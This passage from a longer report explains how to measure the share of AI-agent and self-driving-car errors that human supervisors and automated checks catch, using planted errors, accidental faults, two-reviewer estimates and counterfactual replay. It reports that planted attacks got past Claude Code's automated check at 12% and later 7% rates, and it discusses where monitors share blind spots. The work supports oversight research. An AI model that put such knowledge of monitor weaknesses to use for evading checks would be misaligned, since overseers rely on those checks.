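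Planting errors also changes the share of errors people catch, which is what it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share when errors are more common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that real targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in airport baggage checks and cancer screening. The planted images at Buser's airport must therefore have outnumbered real threats several times over.

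*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted targets affect a search. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a real T. When 50 planted Ts were mixed in, with feedback after each, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, planting raised the share of real targets found from 68% to about 76%.

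The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for two letters but the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter. Becker and colleagues concluded that planting works by making a target seem more common, rather than by giving feedback.

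A company that plants errors all year therefore gets a catch rate that is roughly right for that year, at least for errors like the planted ones. A company that plants them for only one month can't apply the result to the other eleven, when errors are rarer and supervisors probably catch a smaller share of them. To compare catch rates between two years, a company has to plant errors at the same rate in both.

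A company can easily plant an error for someone supervising a coding agent by displaying a different command, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. Choosing which errors to plant is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong without any outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A company that planted only visible failures would overestimate how often its supervisors catch errors.

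Researchers also test AI reviewers with planted errors, and detection rates there also vary with the type of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) compared several systems on 115 scientific papers, each containing one deliberate error. The best system found 27% of the errors. AI-Scientist-v2 found 21% overall, but 27% of the errors in conclusions and only 9% of those in findings. If it caught ten errors in ordinary work, the average rate would imply about 48 errors in total, but there would be about 111 if all the errors were in findings.

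Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. In Apollo Research's tests, Claude Code's automated check missed 12% of planted attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warned against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo had designed the attacks to expose weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Errors that arrive by accident

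Occasionally a malfunction introduces errors, so no one has to plant them. Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. The tool marked some high-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a manager's approval to drop these.

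The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Workers overrode the tool in 34% of all the cases it had marked for mandatory investigation, and in 43% of those it had marked by mistake.

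They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. More than half of these investigations into underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Nobody knew about the fault at the time, so the workers were not reacting to a test, and their decisions affected real families. Such evidence is scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

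As with refusals of Claude Code's prompts, the override rate alone is a poor measure of errors. Suppose workers override 33% of correct markings and 43% of mistaken ones. If mistaken markings doubled from 10% to 20% of the total, the override rate would rise only from 34% to 35%.

The study has limits that planted errors would avoid. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not choose which cases the fault affected or how badly, and most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, which were themselves only predictions. The workers could also look up the original records and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

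A company that operates an agent can search its records for similar accidents. For example, an update might cause a coding agent to save files in the wrong folder for three days until engineers fix it. If this happened in 200 sessions and users stopped it in 50, they caught 25% of those errors. If a similar fault occurred a year later, comparing the two rates would show whether users had become less watchful, though only for mistakes of that kind.

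### Comparing two reviewers

A company can also estimate how many errors a supervisor misses in ordinary work, without planting any, if two people review the work independently. Suppose a supervisor stops 30 errors. An auditor then checks the same commands without seeing the supervisor's answers and finds 20 errors, 12 of which the supervisor had stopped.

The supervisor caught 12 of the auditor's 20 errors, or 60%. If the supervisor caught 60% of all errors, the 30 they stopped imply a total of 50. The general formula is

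total errors = supervisor's errors × auditor's errors ÷ errors both found

which here gives 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. Together they found 38 different errors, so about 12 escaped both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The comparison can show why interventions fell. If the supervisor stops only 15 errors in the next quarter, including 6 of the 20 that the auditor finds, the supervisor's catch rate has dropped from 60% to 30%. The estimated total number of errors is still 50, so the agent has not improved.

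The formula works only if the auditor is as likely to find an error the supervisor missed as one the supervisor caught. In practice, the same errors tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose the agent made 100 errors, half of them obvious and half too subtle for either person to notice. The supervisor catches 60% of the obvious errors and the auditor 40%. The counts are again 30, 20 and 12, so the formula again gives an estimate of 50, but 62 errors have escaped both people instead of 12.

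Shared blind spots can also exaggerate an agent's progress. For example, an agent might make 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones that every reviewer misses. If an update cuts the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't change the number of subtle ones, the estimated total falls from 50 to 10. The company would report a fivefold improvement, although the actual total had fallen only from 100 to 60.

The estimate can be too high if the two people look for different things. A supervisor who watches for dangerous commands and an auditor who looks for coding mistakes might find only 4 of the same errors, and the formula would then give a total of 150.

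Anthropic's test included a known total of 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can check the formula by treating the testers as one reviewer and the automated check as the other. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, the check stopped 937, and both stopped 137. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of about 978, which is only 7% too low. But it also implies that 35 commands got past both reviewers, when 110 did. The check stopped 96% of the commands that testers refused but 89% of all the dangerous commands, so people tended to refuse the ones that were also easier for the check to catch.

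Reviewers with different weaknesses give a better estimate, because two copies of the same AI model, or two engineers with the same training, are likely to overlook the same errors. A company could also plant a few subtle errors in the work that both reviewers check, to see whether either notices them.

A second reviewer may also catch more errors, which planting alone doesn't always achieve. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. But Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets, and warn that the extra labour may be too expensive. To estimate a catch rate, the auditor can review a random sample of the work, which takes much less labour than checking everything twice.

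### Replaying the takeovers

An auditor can judge a command by reading it, but can't tell from a written record whether a car would have hit a cyclist if nobody had taken over. Engineers can estimate this by simulating what the software would have done without the takeover, a method called counterfactual replay. According to Fortune (2016), when Google replayed the 69 safety-related takeovers described earlier, 13 ended with the car touching something. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of those cases, and another driver's reckless behaviour would have caused the other three. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones.

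The 13 simulated contacts are a better measure of the car than the 69 takeovers. Drivers who became more relaxed might skip many of the other 56, which would lower the takeover count even though the car drove as before. If they also missed some of the dangerous moments, the car would hit something, and the company would record a real contact instead of a simulated one. The total of real and simulated contacts therefore depends much less on the driver than the takeover count does. An early takeover doesn't remove an event from this total, though it can remove one from California's hard-braking reports.

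Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later published such a total. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. In eight, an airbag inflated or probably would have. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, but noted that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often severe crashes would happen.

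In the Phoenix study, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since at least 27 did lead to one, the cars must have left autonomous mode more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. That is almost 60 times the rate Waymo reported in California for the same year. The roads were different, and the Phoenix study counted every exit from autonomous mode, including routine ones. A company could change the number of such exits by thousands without changing the number of contacts.

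We can learn less about the drivers from the 47 contacts. Simulation suggests that takeovers prevented 27 contacts, but this doesn't reliably show what share of dangerous situations the drivers caught. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and even an alert driver could have done little about most of those.

Waymo's engineers started the simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings at the moment of takeover. They then simulated the next few seconds using the software version that the car had been running. At first they assumed that other road users moved as they had in reality. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, the engineers replaced that person's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

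Schwall and colleagues explain why this is necessary with the example of a Waymo that slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The operator takes over and drives on, so the vehicle behind never needs to brake. If the engineers replayed the scene without the takeover but kept that vehicle's recorded path, it would hit the slowing Waymo from behind, although a real driver would probably have braked.

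The result therefore depends on assumptions about how other people would behave. In one case, a vehicle drove towards a Waymo in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the oncoming vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. Under a different assumption, the collision might not have been counted.

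The simulation can also miss collisions, for example if a real driver would have been distracted at the critical moment. Waymo's model produced only one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses instead. Outsiders also have to trust Waymo's judgement, because the model is proprietary.

Even an accurate simulation of contacts would miss errors like Koopman's example of running a red light on an empty street, where the car hits nothing whether or not the driver takes over.

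Replay can be more exact for software agents, because engineers can restore a test environment to an earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for testing whether correcting a particular step would have rescued a failed task. The software repeats every recorded action up to that step and checks that each response is identical to the original. It then substitutes the corrected action and runs the agent from there to the end several times.

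The method also includes a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from the same point. Suppose the agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs after the correction and in 4 of 10 after the placebo. In that case, the correction raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, since the agent would often have recovered by itself. Without the placebo, a company might credit all seven successes to the person who proposed the correction.

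*RESCUE* (2026) uses a similar test to estimate whether acting on an alarm raised while a robot works was worthwhile. It restores a saved state of the robot and runs many continuations with and without an intervention. Before trusting the results, the researchers turn off all random variation and check that the restored run reproduces the original.

A coding agent's real working environment is harder to restore than a test environment. Colleagues may have since edited the same files, a website may have changed, and nobody can take back an email already received by a customer. A company could replay interventions in a copy of the code, but it would have to leave out those that depended on anything outside the code.

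### Giving today's supervisors the old agent

Replay can show how many interventions were needed. A company that only wants to know why this year's count is lower than last year's can test this by having its current supervisors oversee last year's agent for a while.

| Supervisors | Agent | Interventions per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | Old | 50 |
| Today | Old | 40 |
| Today | New | 25 |

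Interventions fell from 50 to 25. The agent is the same in the first two rows, so the fall from 50 to 40 comes from the supervisors, who may have become less watchful or learned to ignore harmless actions. The supervisors are the same in the last two rows, so the fall from 40 to 25 comes from the agent.

The split of 10 and 15 depends on which change came first. As the formula for the intervention rate implies, the two changes multiply when needless interventions are rare. The supervisors' change multiplied the count by 0.8, and the new agent multiplied it by 0.625. If the company had given last year's supervisors the new agent first, the count would have fallen from 50 to about 31, and the agent's share would have been about 19 instead of 15. The two ratios are safer to report than the two differences because they don't depend on the order.

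The company also has to give both agents the same mix of tasks and the same settings, since a change in the default permissions could account for the whole difference. It has to test them on enough work, too. If 50 and 40 were the actual numbers of interventions, the gap could easily be luck, whereas a gap between 500 and 400 probably would not be.

Supervisors should not know which agent they are watching, because someone who knows they have the old agent may be more careful. But they may work it out from the agent's style or from how often it fails. Once they notice more errors, they may watch more closely, and the intervention count would climb from 40 back towards 50. The company would then underestimate how much its supervisors had changed. A short test reduces this problem but produces fewer interventions to count, so it is better to have many supervisors each use the old agent briefly.

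Even in a well-run test, the new agent can change how closely people supervise it, and the test results will include that effect. If people check the new agent less because its work looks more polished, some of the fall from 40 to 25 interventions comes from weaker checking. Planting the same errors in both agents' work would reveal this. If supervisors catch 60% of the planted errors with the old agent and 45% with the new one, their catch rate has fallen by a quarter. Interventions fell by 37.5%, so if needless interventions are rare, the new agent's errors fell by only about 17% (0.625 / 0.75 ≈ 0.83).

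Having some of Anthropic's staff use August's version of the agent again in December would have helped to explain why their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If they had intervened 5.4 times per session with it on the same kind of work, the fall would have come from the new version. If they had intervened 3.3 times, it would have come from the staff.

Waymo's engineers can make the comparison with less effort, and without supervisors, by replaying a recorded takeover with newer software to see whether it handles the same scene better. Schwall and colleagues chose not to publish such results for the 2019 events because Waymo had used those events to improve the newer software, which could have made the comparison misleading. The comparison would also have covered only the scenes where the old software got into trouble, so it could not have revealed new errors elsewhere.

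A company can avoid both problems by running the old and new agents on a fixed set of tasks that neither has encountered before. Rabanser and colleagues ran similar tests on 15 AI models. They repeated each task several times to see whether the outcome varied, reworded the instructions, and deliberately caused failures in the agents' tools, such as timeouts. Across models released over two years, accuracy improved much more than reliability. An agent's average success rate may therefore rise while its errors stay hard to predict.

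Results on a fixed set of tasks don't depend on a supervisor, so a company can compare them with its intervention count. If the new agent makes half as many errors on the fixed tasks but supervisors stop only a fifth as many errors at work, the share of errors they catch may have fallen to two-fifths of its former level. This estimate assumes that the agent has improved as much at work as on the test, which may not be true because real work usually includes vague requests and unfamiliar codebases that the fixed tasks leave out.
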